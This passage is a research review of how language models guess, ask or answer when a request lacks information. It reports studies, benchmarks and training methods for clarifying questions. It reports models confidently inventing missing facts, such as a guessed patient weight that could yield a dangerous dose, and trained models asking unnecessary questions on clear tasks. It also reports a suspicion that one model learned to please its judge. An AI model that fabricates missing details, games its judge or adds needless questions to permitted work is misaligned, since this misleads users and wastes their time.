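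| Model | Length, original (tokens) | Length, number missing (tokens) | Identified the gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 348 | 838 | 55.7 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on R1's answers (reasoning) | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5 |

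The first three models wrote slightly less when a number was missing, while the reasoning models wrote two to four times as much. Most of the reasoning models also identified the gap less often. The exception was o1, which identified it more often than any other model in the table, so reasoning doesn't necessarily have this effect. But even o1 missed the gap in more than 40% of the problems.

Fan and colleagues found that reasoning models often noticed the missing premise early but kept writing, returning to the question and guessing what the user had intended. When asked only "What is the value of *a*?", DeepSeek R1 wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal signs of whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

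All three sets of tests used models from 2025 or earlier and questions designed to be unanswerable. Many of the questions look like ordinary school problems with a line missing. If a model was trained on thousands of similar problems, all solvable, it is somewhat reasonable for it to treat these as solvable too. This is harder to justify for the prednisone question, where a made-up weight could lead to a dangerous dose.

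### What happens after a wrong guess?

A wrong guess would matter less if the user could easily correct it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models instructions in pieces. They split complete tasks from existing tests into "shards" that together contained the same information. For example, one task asks how much profit Josh makes on a house. The simulated user first asks about a friend's profit from selling his home, then adds the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the increase in value over the following turns.

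GPT-4o-mini played the user. It revealed at most one shard of the instruction per turn and, if the tested model asked a question, chose the shard that answered it. The tested model wasn't told that more information was coming. It could attempt an answer in every turn, and only its best attempt counted. The researchers ran 15 models on six kinds of task, ten times for each instruction, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

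On average, scores were 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. The table shows the results for two of the strongest models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | GPT-4.1, complete instruction | GPT-4.1, in pieces | Gemini 2.5 Pro, complete instruction | Gemini 2.5 Pro, in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 72.6 | 97.4 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 97.3 | 43.8 |
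| Calls to other software | 94.7 | 62.9 | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 28.6 | 54.8 | 46.2 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 70.7 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 | 24.9 |

When Laban and colleagues put all the shards of the instructions in a single message, models kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording doesn't explain most of the loss.

The researchers also examined how much the results varied between runs. For the ten scores *S* on one instruction, they defined aptitude *A* as the 90th percentile and unreliability *U* as the distance between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

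$$A = S_{90}, \qquad U = S_{90} - S_{10}$$

A model that solves a task in six of ten runs has an average score of 60, but its aptitude and its unreliability are both 100. When instructions arrived in pieces, aptitude fell by only 16%, while unreliability more than doubled. The models could often still solve the task, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

One reason seems to be that models answered too early. For database queries and calls to other software, they usually attempted a full answer in the first turn, when most information was still missing. The timing of first attempts varied enough to analyze only for Python functions and mathematics. In those tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the turns and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth.

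This comparison may exaggerate the harm of answering early. Each conversation ended as soon as the model answered correctly. If the researchers measured timing against the turns that actually took place, a correct first attempt always fell in the last fifth, which would raise the score for late answers. But this effect can't explain why scores also rose across the four earlier groups, from 30.9 to 40.5, 51.7 and 60.4.

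Answers also grew with each attempt, another sign that early guesses do lasting damage. By the end, they were typically 20% to 300% longer than answers to the complete instruction. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer, at 850 characters instead of 668. Laban and colleagues think models build on their earlier attempts and fail to remove assumptions that the user has since contradicted.

Conversations with longer replies also had lower scores. The comparison was between conversations in which the same model worked on the same instruction, so neither the model nor the difficulty of the task can explain the difference. Average scores fell from 40.7 in the fifth of conversations with the shortest replies to 35.6 in the fifth with the longest. For Python functions, they fell from 55.3 to 42.5. The exception was calls to other software, where the shortest replies did worst. A long reply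 may contain more guesses about what the user wants, which the model then reads in later turns.

Simple remedies helped only a little. Warning the model that the request might be incomplete improved scores by about 1%. Repeating all the earlier information in every turn recovered only some of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, did no better than the rest. The researchers recommend that users collect all the requirements in one message and start a new conversation.

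The simulated user was more cooperative than many real users because it always supplied every detail eventually. It also revealed one fact per message, which people don't usually do. Experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggest that this difference matters less than it might seem, because both models did much worse even when the instruction was split into just two parts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problem may not be permanent. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes the gap as "largely closeable", based on training five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on the same kind of task.

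### What developers leave out of their prompts

Developers who build a product on a language model write a prompt that applies to every conversation, and they can't foresee everything it should cover. The developer of a travel assistant, for example, may specify a friendly tone but forget to mention visas. The model can't clear this up by asking the traveler, who doesn't know what the developer wanted.

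In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked the answers against all of them.

In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Models were much better at meeting unstated requirements about format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), than those that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). A visa reminder is also needed only in certain situations, and omitting it is more harmful than missing a format requirement. On average, leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 percentage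 points.

These lucky guesses were also unstable. When a new model version replaced an old one, 5.9% of unstated requirements got worse by more than 20%, almost twice the share for stated ones. After one update in 2024, GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim. Results for unstated requirements also varied more than twice as much as results for stated ones when other parts of the prompt changed. A developer who tests a prompt once and finds that it works may be relying on behavior specific to that model.

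Stating every requirement in the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem. As Yang and colleagues added requirements to a prompt, models followed each one less reliably, with a drop of up to 19%. Stating only the requirements that a model didn't already meet by default worked better. Models have since become better at following long instructions, so detailed prompts may reduce reliability less now, but a model that meets an unstated requirement may still have done so by luck.

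### Questions about a picture

People leave out even more when they can point to something. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son et al., 2026) collects 653 real questions with images from Korean websites. In one, someone who has taken down a ceiling hook asks how to remove "this", meaning the part that is left. GPT-5.1 rewrote every question to include the missing context, and people corrected the rewrites.

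The rewritten questions raised the scores of all six models by 8 to 22 points out of 100. GPT-5 went from 48.0 to 57.6, and its smallest version, GPT-5 Nano, from 21.2 to 43.0. Web search helped GPT-5 less than the rewriting did, probably because a model can't search for something it hasn't identified.

Part of this gain comes from rewritten questions that solve some of the problem in advance. One user asks whether there are more baby dragons than the three in a screenshot, and the rewritten question names the game and the mission. The original question was clear to anyone who knew the game, but after the rewrite the model no longer had to recognize the picture. This may be why small models gained the most. Choi and colleagues had also removed questions that three older models could answer easily, so the effect on everyday questions is probably smaller. They measured only the quality of the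 answers, not whether models asked the user for help.

### Do agents ask before they act?

An agent that guesses at a missing detail may carry out many steps before anyone notices. The most recent tests of how models handle missing information focus on agents and include models from late 2025 and 2026.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on seven tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated workplace, and let them decide whether to ask the user anything. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of its sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, so it had to find or assume whatever was missing. The two models that did ask typically did so about halfway through a task.

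These rates are far higher than the maximum of 5% that Su and Cardie found, but the situations differ. The agents had a specific tool for asking the user, which may have encouraged them to ask. An office task also usually depends on more details than a trivia question.

GPT-5.2 asked more than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its questions were more specific, but it completed 3% of its sessions successfully, compared with 11% for Claude. For example, GPT-5.2 asked whether "Q1" referred to the financial or calendar year, while Claude asked more generally about the output format. With about 100 sessions per model and so few successes, other differences between the models could easily explain the result.

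*LHAW* (2026) found similar differences between models from different developers. It used a language model to judge the questions that agents asked during long tasks with missing information. Among trials in which the agent asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38%. Gemini models were the most likely to ask too little, doing so in 31%. The most common fault overall was packing several questions into one.

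The simulated user in LHAW would supply everything in the original task, but the agents still did worse than with complete instructions. Across all models, agents asked too few questions in 26% of trials overall and 48% of failed trials. Poor questioning may have caused some of those failures, but harder tasks may also require more questions and fail more often for other reasons.

Some newer agents ask for exactly what is missing. *AM-Bench* (2026) describes a task in which the agent had to filter bank transactions, but the instructions didn't name the company or say where to save the result. An OpenAI model that the paper calls GPT-Sol asked for both, as well as the format. When the instructions were complete, it finished the same task without asking. It behaved correctly both times, but one pair of runs doesn't show how often this happens.

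*SWE-Clar* (2026) tested nine leading models on software projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelance work. The agents received incomplete requests and could question the client before writing the software. Asking questions improved the results, but agents given the full requirements at the start still did better. *SWE-Clar* also tested separately whether each agent could answer questions about what the client wanted. The answers and the code sometimes disagreed on individual requirements, so an agent that can state a requirement correctly may still deliver software that doesn't meet it.

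## Why do models answer when they could ask, and can training change that?

The leading explanation is that raters judge a model's reply before the user has responded to it, so a complete guess can look better than a question whose benefit comes later. This explanation was proposed as speculation, and there is little direct evidence for it. Training can make small models ask questions far more often and can improve their final answers, but several trained models also ask questions when the user has already given enough information. Most of the experiments use simulated users, which don't lose patience when they are asked questions.

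### Judging a question before anyone answers it

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) hypothesize that models answer when they could ask because of how preference data is collected. Raters usually see the conversation so far and several candidates for the next reply. If one candidate answers the request and another asks what the user meant, raters have to imagine how the conversation would continue after the question. They may choose the answer, even if it rests on an assumption, because the question hasn't led to one yet. The paper does not examine raters' choices to see whether this happens.

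Earlier work on preference data fits the idea. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by a language model, and found a question in 13.77% of the preferred answers and 18.35% of the rejected ones. These figures include all questions, both requests for clarification and offers such as "Would you like an example?" Rejected answers may also have been worse in other ways.

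Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, first with SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from a language model. At ten points in each stage, they had the model write the helper's next message in real conversations between people seeking emotional support and their helpers. They checked whether the model asked clarifying questions, asked follow-up questions and acknowledged what the person had said in the same places as the human helper. SFT had no clear effect on this agreement, but more DPO training reduced it for all three behaviors. Agreement also fell in Llama 7B models after preference training on human feedback, so ratings from a language model can't be the only cause.

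After DPO, the timing of Mistral's requests for clarification matched that of human helpers less closely, but these results don't show that it asked less often. It asked for clarification in 0.9% of its messages after DPO and 0.5% after SFT, a difference within the margin of error. Human helpers asked in 3.1% of theirs.

Raters can also disagree because they read the request differently. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had compared each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where nobody had a strong preference. In the samples the researchers analyzed by hand, under-specified prompts contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements. For the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," one answer described a database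 server and the other started to act like one.

When raters disagree about which answer is better, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. The reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested favored one answer about as strongly when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Using the difference between two answers' rewards to identify disputed pairs worked slightly worse than guessing. Training on such rewards encourages a chat model to answer the most popular reading of a prompt and ignore the others.

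The most direct evidence about clarifying questions comes from judge models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that, on a set of under-specified prompts, a judge gave clarifying questions an average of 6.94 out of 10, compared with 8.48 for answers that covered several readings. They also examined 50 WildBench prompts that were likely to divide raters. In six under-specified cases, one of the competing models asked for clarification, and it lost five times. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and a judge model's preferences may differ from people's. The average scores also don't compare questions with a simple guess, but they suggest that a developer who relies on such a judge would reward long answers over questions.

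### A worked example of guessing, asking and covering both

The numbers in this example are invented. A user asks for a week's travel plan for Portland. There is a 70% chance that they mean Portland, Oregon, and a 30% chance that they mean Portland, Maine. A plan for the right city is worth 1, and a plan for the wrong one is worth 0.

If the model guesses Oregon, its answer is worth 0.7 on average. If it asks which city the user means, the result is worth 1 minus the cost *c* of answering the question. If it writes a plan for each city, the result is worth 1 minus the cost *r* of the extra reading. Asking is better than guessing whenever the probability *p* of the likelier reading is low enough:

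$$p < 1 - c$$

With *c* = 0.1, the model should ask unless it is more than 90% sure. The table shows how the choice changes with the effort of reading, the model's confidence and the way a rater scores the reply.

| Situation | Guess | Ask | Cover both | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel plan, *r* = 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Ask |
| Question about the weather, *r* = 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Cover both |
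| Travel plan, model gives Oregon 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 | Guess |
| Travel plan, rater sees only one reply and doesn't mind length | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | Cover both |

Asking is best for a travel plan, because a second plan takes a long time to read. But reading a sentence about the weather in each city takes less effort than answering a question, so in that case it is best to cover both.

In the third row, the model overestimates how likely Oregon is. It guesses because its estimated value for guessing is 0.95, but the user still gets 0.70 on average, 0.20 less than if the model had asked. Preference training could produce this kind of error, since a reward can turn a moderate preference for one answer into near certainty.

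The fourth row combines the single-turn hypothesis with length bias. The rater gives the question no credit because it doesn't provide a plan, and gives the long answer full credit because the rater ignores the extra effort of reading it. Giving no credit is an extreme assumption, as the judge's score of 6.94 out of 10 shows. But any rater who undervalues the question or ignores the effort of reading still pushes the model toward long answers instead of questions.

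Overconfidence about what the prompt means therefore pushes a model toward a single guess, while length bias pushes it toward covering everything. Both can still affect the same answer, as when a model picks Oregon without mentioning Maine and then pads the plan with details nobody requested.

The example doesn't allow for the user correcting a wrong guess. If a corrected plan is worth 0.8, counting the user's extra effort, guessing is worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, which is more than asking. This depends on the model recovering well from its mistake, and Laban and colleagues found that models often don't.

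### Are models too sure of one reading?

Su and Cardie found that most models flagged most ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, yet hardly ever asked for clarification. This suggests that overconfidence about the reading is not the whole explanation. In the example, a model that gives Oregon 70% should guess only if the penalty for asking a clarifying question is more than 0.3, or nearly a third of the value of a correct answer. A model that detects an ambiguity and still guesses behaves as though the penalty were that large, as one would expect if its training had given questions too little credit.

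The finding still doesn't rule out overconfidence. Many of the models flagged clear questions almost as often as ambiguous ones, so some of the apparent recognition was probably a tendency to label any request ambiguous. A model can also identify two Portlands as possible readings and still assign a 95% probability to the one in Oregon. To separate the explanations, researchers could have a model estimate the probability of each reading, then check whether it asks for clarification more often when the probabilities are close.

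The length explanation predicts that models will cover several readings, but in the experiments by Herlihy and colleagues, GPT-4 usually answered directly. Length bias may explain why such answers are long, but not why the model chose a single reading.

### Rating a question by what happens next

Zhang, Knox and Choi delayed the rating of a clarifying question until the conversation reached a final answer, and based the preference on that answer. They tested the method on short factual questions for which people had found one or more correct answers. One of their examples uses the word "football", which means different sports to different users.

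The model first proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. For each clarifying question, a second model simulated *k* users, one for each correct answer, and replied as each of them would. The model then answered each user. Each candidate's score was the share of users who got the answer they expected:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is the answer user *i* expected and *ŷ<sub>i</sub>* is the answer they got. If a question has two correct answers, a direct answer can satisfy only one of the two users and scores at most 0.5. A clarifying question that separates the two readings can score 1. If a clarifying question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer is preferred. The researchers turned these scores into preferences for DPO.

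This scoring favors asking more than the worked example does. Each answer gets one simulated user, however common that reading is, so a 70–30 split becomes 50–50. Asking is also penalized only in a tie, so even a tiny improvement justifies a question.

The researchers started from three base models because the instruction-tuned versions had already trained on the same questions. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the models to ask, with clarifying questions that GPT-4 had written. To write them, GPT-4 needed the possible answers to each original question. Human annotators supplied some of these answers, and the researchers got others by sampling Llama 2 7B, a base model, 20 times per question. They chose a base model because earlier work, including Kadavath and colleagues', had found base models well calibrated. A chat model with a sharpened output distribution might have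 given the same answer every time and missed answers that fit other readings of the question.

The table shows F1 scores on 1,960 test questions. F1 rises when more users get their expected answer and falls when the model gives answers that no user expected. GPT-4 simulated the users.

| Behavior and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, SFT | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
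| Always asks, SFT | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with simulated next turn | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, SFT | 21.3 | 28.2 | 20.3 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with simulated next turn | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulating the next turn raised F1 by about 4 to 5 points over the single-turn reward model, Starling-RM-7B-alpha, which was trained on 3.8 million comparisons. Both versions always asked a clarifying question, so the result shows that a single-turn reward model chooses poorly among such questions. It doesn't test whether the model scores a guess above a question.

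The models that could choose whether to ask come closer to that test. After DPO, they asked for clarification on 56% to 61% of the questions, up from 12% to 43% after SFT. This suggests that preferences that depend on the next turn can make a model ask more. But Zhang, Knox and Choi did not train a matching version with single-turn preferences between questions and answers, so their results don't show whether ordinary ratings would have made the models ask less.

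Surprisingly, asking helped slightly more on clear questions than on ambiguous ones. Compared with always answering, always asking raised Llama 2's F1 from 25.4 to 38.3 on questions with only one correct answer and from 16.8 to 28.2 on ambiguous ones. The advantage over the single-turn reward model was also larger on clear questions for all three models. Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions can help a model find the right answer even when nothing is ambiguous. The gains could also come from hints in the simulated users' replies, since GPT-4 saw the expected answer before writing them. The researchers excluded replies that contained this answer, but a reply can narrow down the possibilities without stating it.

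Deciding when to ask was harder than asking. The paper reports a 3% gain in accuracy over existing methods. With Llama 2, its method made the right decision about answering directly 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.7% and 60.1% for two other methods. A direct answer counts as the right choice only if the question is clear and the model answers it correctly. The model's decisions agreed 53.7% of the time with human labels of which questions were ambiguous. Asking equally often but at random would have agreed 52.1% of the time.

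A single model that both asked the questions and gave the final answers also scored 2 to 4 F1 points lower than two separate models. A chat product would normally use one model for both.

### Ambiguity that depends on the model

Human labels may be the wrong training target if a model hasn't learned all the interpretations that people see. When Zhang, Knox and Choi trained models only on clarifying questions based on Llama 2's own answers, Llama 2 reached an F1 of 28.3, compared with 25.9 with questions based on human answers. The gain was smaller for the other two models, which may have learned different things from Llama 2.

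In October 2026, Tang and colleagues proposed treating ambiguity as partly a property of the model. They separate "world ambiguity", the number of correct answers a question allows, from "model ambiguity", the number of those answers that a particular model can produce. If *W*(*x*) is the set of correct answers to a question *x*, the model's set is:

$$M(x) = \{\,y \in W(x) : p(y \mid x) > 0\,\}$$

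One proposed rule for responding depends on the number of possible answers, ignoring in practice those with negligible probability. The model should abstain if there are none, answer if there is one, and ask if there are more.

They estimated the set with their rewritten questions. Dropping the answers that a model didn't repeat removed many false readings but few valid ones. The method recovered the set better than the alternatives in seven of 12 combinations of model and dataset. Simply telling a model to list all plausible answers worked well for larger models such as GPT-5.5.

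The estimates were also the best overall guide to whether a model should answer, ask or abstain. Putting the rule in the prompt brought little consistent improvement, so writing out the possible answers first seems to help. But the researchers used the same rule to define the right action, so the test shows that the rule can be applied, not that applying it would make users better off.

Under this rule, a model that knows only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book* should answer without asking, even if the user meant the cartoon, which is hard to accept. If the model knows that the cartoon exists but not who is in it, asking would still help, because the model could tell a user who meant the cartoon that it doesn't know the cast. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out readings a model recognizes but can't answer.

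Their rule also ignores how likely each reading is. A second reading with a 1% probability counts as much as one with 49%, provided the model can answer both. In the Portland example, the decision depends on this difference. Estimating those probabilities brings back the problem of calibration, and a model that training has sharpened may rarely produce the less likely answer.

### Rewarding questions about the missing details

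Tang and colleagues estimated what a model knows without retraining it, whereas Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, used reinforcement learning to train a model to ask for specific missing details. They built AskBench from existing questions in mathematics, medicine, science and general reasoning. For one half of the benchmark, a language model removed important details or made them vaguer, then listed what was missing. For example, a question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes and sudden chest pain became one about "a patient" with chest pain. The questions in the other half contain added false claims for the model being tested to correct.

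A judge model, Qwen3-30B, held the complete question and played the user. It revealed a detail only if the tested model asked for it, and a final answer was due by the third turn. The training used the same kind of conversation and gave these rewards:

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers too early | −2.0 |
| Asks about none of the missing details | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of them | 0.8 |
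| Asks about all of them | 1.0 |
| Gives a correct final answer | 1.0 |
| Gives a wrong final answer | −1.0 |
| Is still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

This credits a good question immediately, unlike an ordinary single-turn rating. The next table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B and several comparisons. The first two columns of figures come from AskBench's questions with missing details, and the last two come from IN3, a separate set of vague and clear tasks.

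| Model | Correct final answers (%) | Got all missing details before answering (%) | Asked on vague tasks (%) | Answered clear tasks directly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 49.5 | 11.8 | 17.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.7 | 12.4 | 11.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.2 | 21.4 | 64.7 | 100 |
| Prompt that tells the model to ask first | 49.1 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training | 61.5 | 67.9 | 94.1 | 62.5 |

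The trained model gave more correct answers than much larger models because it asked for what it needed. A prompt that told a model to ask first also worked fairly well without training. But Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 56.7% of questions correctly even though it rarely got all the missing details, so many of those details were either easy to guess or unnecessary. In a check of 50 such questions, the list of missing details was complete or nearly complete for 45.

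After training, the model asked unnecessary questions on 37.5% of the clear tasks, all of which it had previously answered directly. The training conversations all began with something missing or wrong, so the model had no examples in which answering at once was right. The exact rate is uncertain because the published figures for this measure are all multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that there were only about eight clear tasks. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a cautious bias that developers can adjust.

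Supervised fine-tuning on similar conversations was less successful. It raised accuracy on AskBench's incomplete questions to 42.5%, but the model's score on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, fell from 0.526 to 0.247. Reinforcement learning raised the HealthBench score to 0.606.

Some of the other gains are suspiciously large. Accuracy on complete questions from MedQA, a medical exam, rose from 65.3% to 93.6%. A second version, trained to correct false claims, reached 99.2%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 94.3%. The model couldn't ask anything on this test, so better clarification doesn't explain the improvement. The training included questions from another medical exam, which may have taught the model medicine or overlapped with the test. The model may also have learned to write answers that the judge accepts, since the same judge scored its answers in training and on the test. An outside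 judge also ranked the trained model well above the original on AskBench's incomplete questions, so fitting answers to one judge can't easily explain the main result.

### The price of unnecessary questions

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) shows a similar trade-off. After training, its model asked for clarification on 49.5% of ambiguous questions, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it answered 70.5% of clear questions directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o. The reported overall accuracy, which weights both kinds of question equally, was 60.0% for the trained model and 55.5% for GPT-4o.

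In ordinary use, most requests are probably clear enough to answer. Suppose 23% need clarification, about the share that Herlihy and colleagues found to be critically under-specified. GPT-4o would then choose correctly between asking and answering about 77% of the time, and the trained model about 66%.

This comparison treats both mistakes as equally bad. With the values from the Portland example, failing to ask loses 0.2 of a correct answer and an unnecessary question loses 0.1. Over 100 requests, GPT-4o's mistakes would lose the equivalent of 4.2 correct answers and the trained model's 4.6. The trained model asks three times as many needed questions, but under these assumptions it doesn't leave users better off overall. It would if wrong guesses were more harmful, as they might be in medicine.

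Another approach makes these costs part of the training. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trained models to choose between answering, asking and giving several answers under different combinations of costs, a choice close to the one in the worked example. Training raised the average reward for every combination. On AmbigQA, a model given only instructions asked too many questions and gave several answers too often. After training, it answered directly more often and asked for clarification more often on ambiguous questions than on clear ones.

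A model can also learn to ask sparingly. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about tables, then tested it on two sets of ordinary factual questions. It asked for clarification on 5.6% of one set and 9.4% of the other, NQ Open. Its questions were sensible. For example, when a user wanted to know who had won the Oscar for best director "this month", it asked which year they meant. But Zhang, Knox and Choi report that annotators labeled about 56% of the NQ Open questions they examined as ambiguous. The model must therefore have left most of the ambiguous questions unclarified, though many of them may have one reading so likely that guessing is reasonable.

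Tests of clarification involve the same trade-off. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty for irrelevant questions would favor models that make assumptions. Its scoring therefore penalizes such questions lightly at first and more heavily as the user reveals more information.

### What simulated users leave out

People can judge a clarifying question more fairly if they see what it leads to. *Curiosity by Design* (Darji and Lutellier, 2025) showed complete conversations with a coding assistant to ten students with two to four years of coding experience. The assistant first uses a small classifier to check whether a request is clear. If it isn't, a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B asks for the missing information, and the original Gemma-3-1B then writes the answer.

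In one example, a developer pasted an unfinished function with a comment about fetching user data. The original model explained the code instead of completing it. The new assistant asked what data the function should return and what should happen if the request failed, then wrote the code.

The students compared 50 pairs of conversations. They preferred the assistant's final answer to the original model's immediate answer in 82% of cases for precision and focus, and in 66% for correctness. These results suggest that raters value clarification when they can see its benefit, as the single-turn hypothesis predicts. But the students did not rate the same questions without the later turns, so the study doesn't test whether seeing those turns changed their preferences.

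The students also didn't have to answer the assistant's questions, because a larger language model wrote the replies. Every request in the test was deliberately unclear. The experiment therefore didn't measure the effort of replying or the annoyance of unnecessary questions. The classifier was right only 73% of the time, so real users would probably get some unnecessary questions. Darji and Lutellier consider these mistakes minor, but the assistant took an average of 133 seconds to write its questions on their hardware.

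These studies can measure how much a reply improves an answer, but not *c*, the downside of asking in the worked example. The simulated users in "When and How Should an Agent Clarify?" receive a statement of what they meant, and those in AskBench have the complete original question. Real users may misunderstand a clarifying question, ignore it or leave, and some don't yet know what they want.

Zhao and colleagues checked their simulator by replacing it with two other language models, which gave similar replies. This shows that the simulators resemble one another, but it doesn't show that they resemble people. In the chest-pain example, AskBench expects the model to ask for details of the patient's heart tracing. A simulated user can supply them, but a real patient may not know how to read the tracing.

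## When is answering straight away the better choice?

Answering straight away is usually better when the model can infer what the user wants and the user can easily spot and correct a mistake. It is a poor choice when a mistake would do lasting damage or when only the user knows the missing fact. A model can also answer and state its assumption, or answer several interpretations of the prompt at once. Both approaches avoid an extra exchange, but they become less useful as the reply gets longer.

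### The case for answering

A clarifying question takes time from everyone who gets one, including people whose request the model would have understood anyway. A wrong guess takes time only from the people the model misunderstood. Let *q* be the time a user needs to read and answer a question, *k* the time needed to correct a wrong answer, and *p* the chance that the model's first guess is right. On average, answering first saves time when:

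$$(1-p)\,k < q$$

Suppose a clarifying question takes 20 seconds and a correction takes a minute. Answering first is faster on average if the model guesses right more than two-thirds of the time. This assumes that the user notices a wrong answer and that the model answers correctly after a question or a correction.

A first draft can also prompt the user to supply missing details, as a question would. Someone who wants an email to a landlord about broken heating may not say how formal it should be, and may find it easier to read a draft and reply "friendlier, please" than to describe the tone in advance. If the draft leaves a blank for the date the heating failed, the user can see what is missing and still has the rest of the email.

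Models can fill many other gaps from context. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, gives several examples. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument rewritten, and someone who wants a bug fixed probably wants the code kept in the same programming language. Asking about any of these would be tedious.

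Some missing details don't matter much. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered correctly without them.

Questions can be especially disruptive during long tasks. If someone gives an agent an hour's work and goes to lunch, a question after five minutes may stop the work until they return. The agent can avoid this by asking before it starts, or by continuing with the parts that don't depend on the answer.

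How users feel about being asked questions is harder to establish. Askell and colleagues list asking more clarifying questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks among the behaviors that make Claude "more annoying and less useful", but this is a developer's judgment rather than a research result. The students who evaluated Darji and Lutellier's coding assistant never had to reply to its questions, so their evaluations can't show how users feel about doing so. Records of real conversations would be more realistic but hard to interpret, because a user who ignores a question may resent it or may have solved the problem while reading it.

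### People often act first

People who work together don't stop to resolve every ambiguity. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied this in conversations between pairs of people who built structures from colored blocks in a Minecraft-like world. The architect could see the target structure but couldn't touch the blocks, while the builder could place and remove blocks but couldn't see the target.

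The researchers combined existing annotations for 100 of these conversations. The annotations marked 182 clarifying questions, 218 requests for confirmation and 40 ambiguous references, such as "this", "that" or "the red end". Only one of the ambiguous references appeared near the subject of a later clarifying question.

Many of these ambiguities were harmless. When an architect says "that's perfect", it makes little difference whether "that" means the last block or the whole tower. In other cases, the builders guessed, placed the blocks and then asked "like that?" Most of their clarifying questions were about gaps in the task itself, such as "what color blocks?" or "how should they be oriented?"

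Madge and colleagues then gave several language models the same conversations up to the relevant point. The human builders and Llama 2 13B asked no relevant questions at the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the world, while Llama 3.3 70B asked five. When an architect said "now the same thing on the other side", one model asked whether this meant a mirror image. The human builder had gone ahead without asking and later had to make extensive revisions.

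The builder's prompt told the models that they must include a question if an instruction might be unclear, so their questions are not good evidence of how often they would ask in ordinary use. Madge and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability helps models ask questions. Llama 2 asked more when prompted to think step by step, but Llama 3.3 70B, which asked the most, is an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The researchers did not measure whether any of the questions would have improved the finished structure.

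The results show that people can cooperate well without asking about every vague word, but not that chat models should ask as rarely. Builders could safely act first because the architect was watching and blocks are easy to remove. They also checked their work soon afterward, which the tested models did not do. A chat model that writes a ten-page report based on a guess about what the user wants is acting first without that check. It may also recover less well from a wrong guess, since Laban and colleagues suspect that models keep using assumptions the user has already contradicted.

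Human behavior may be a better guide to what a model should ask about. The builders let vague wording pass when it didn't seem to affect the work, but asked about colors and positions that only the architect could see. A model that asks what "it" refers to but makes up a missing measurement is asking about the wrong thing.
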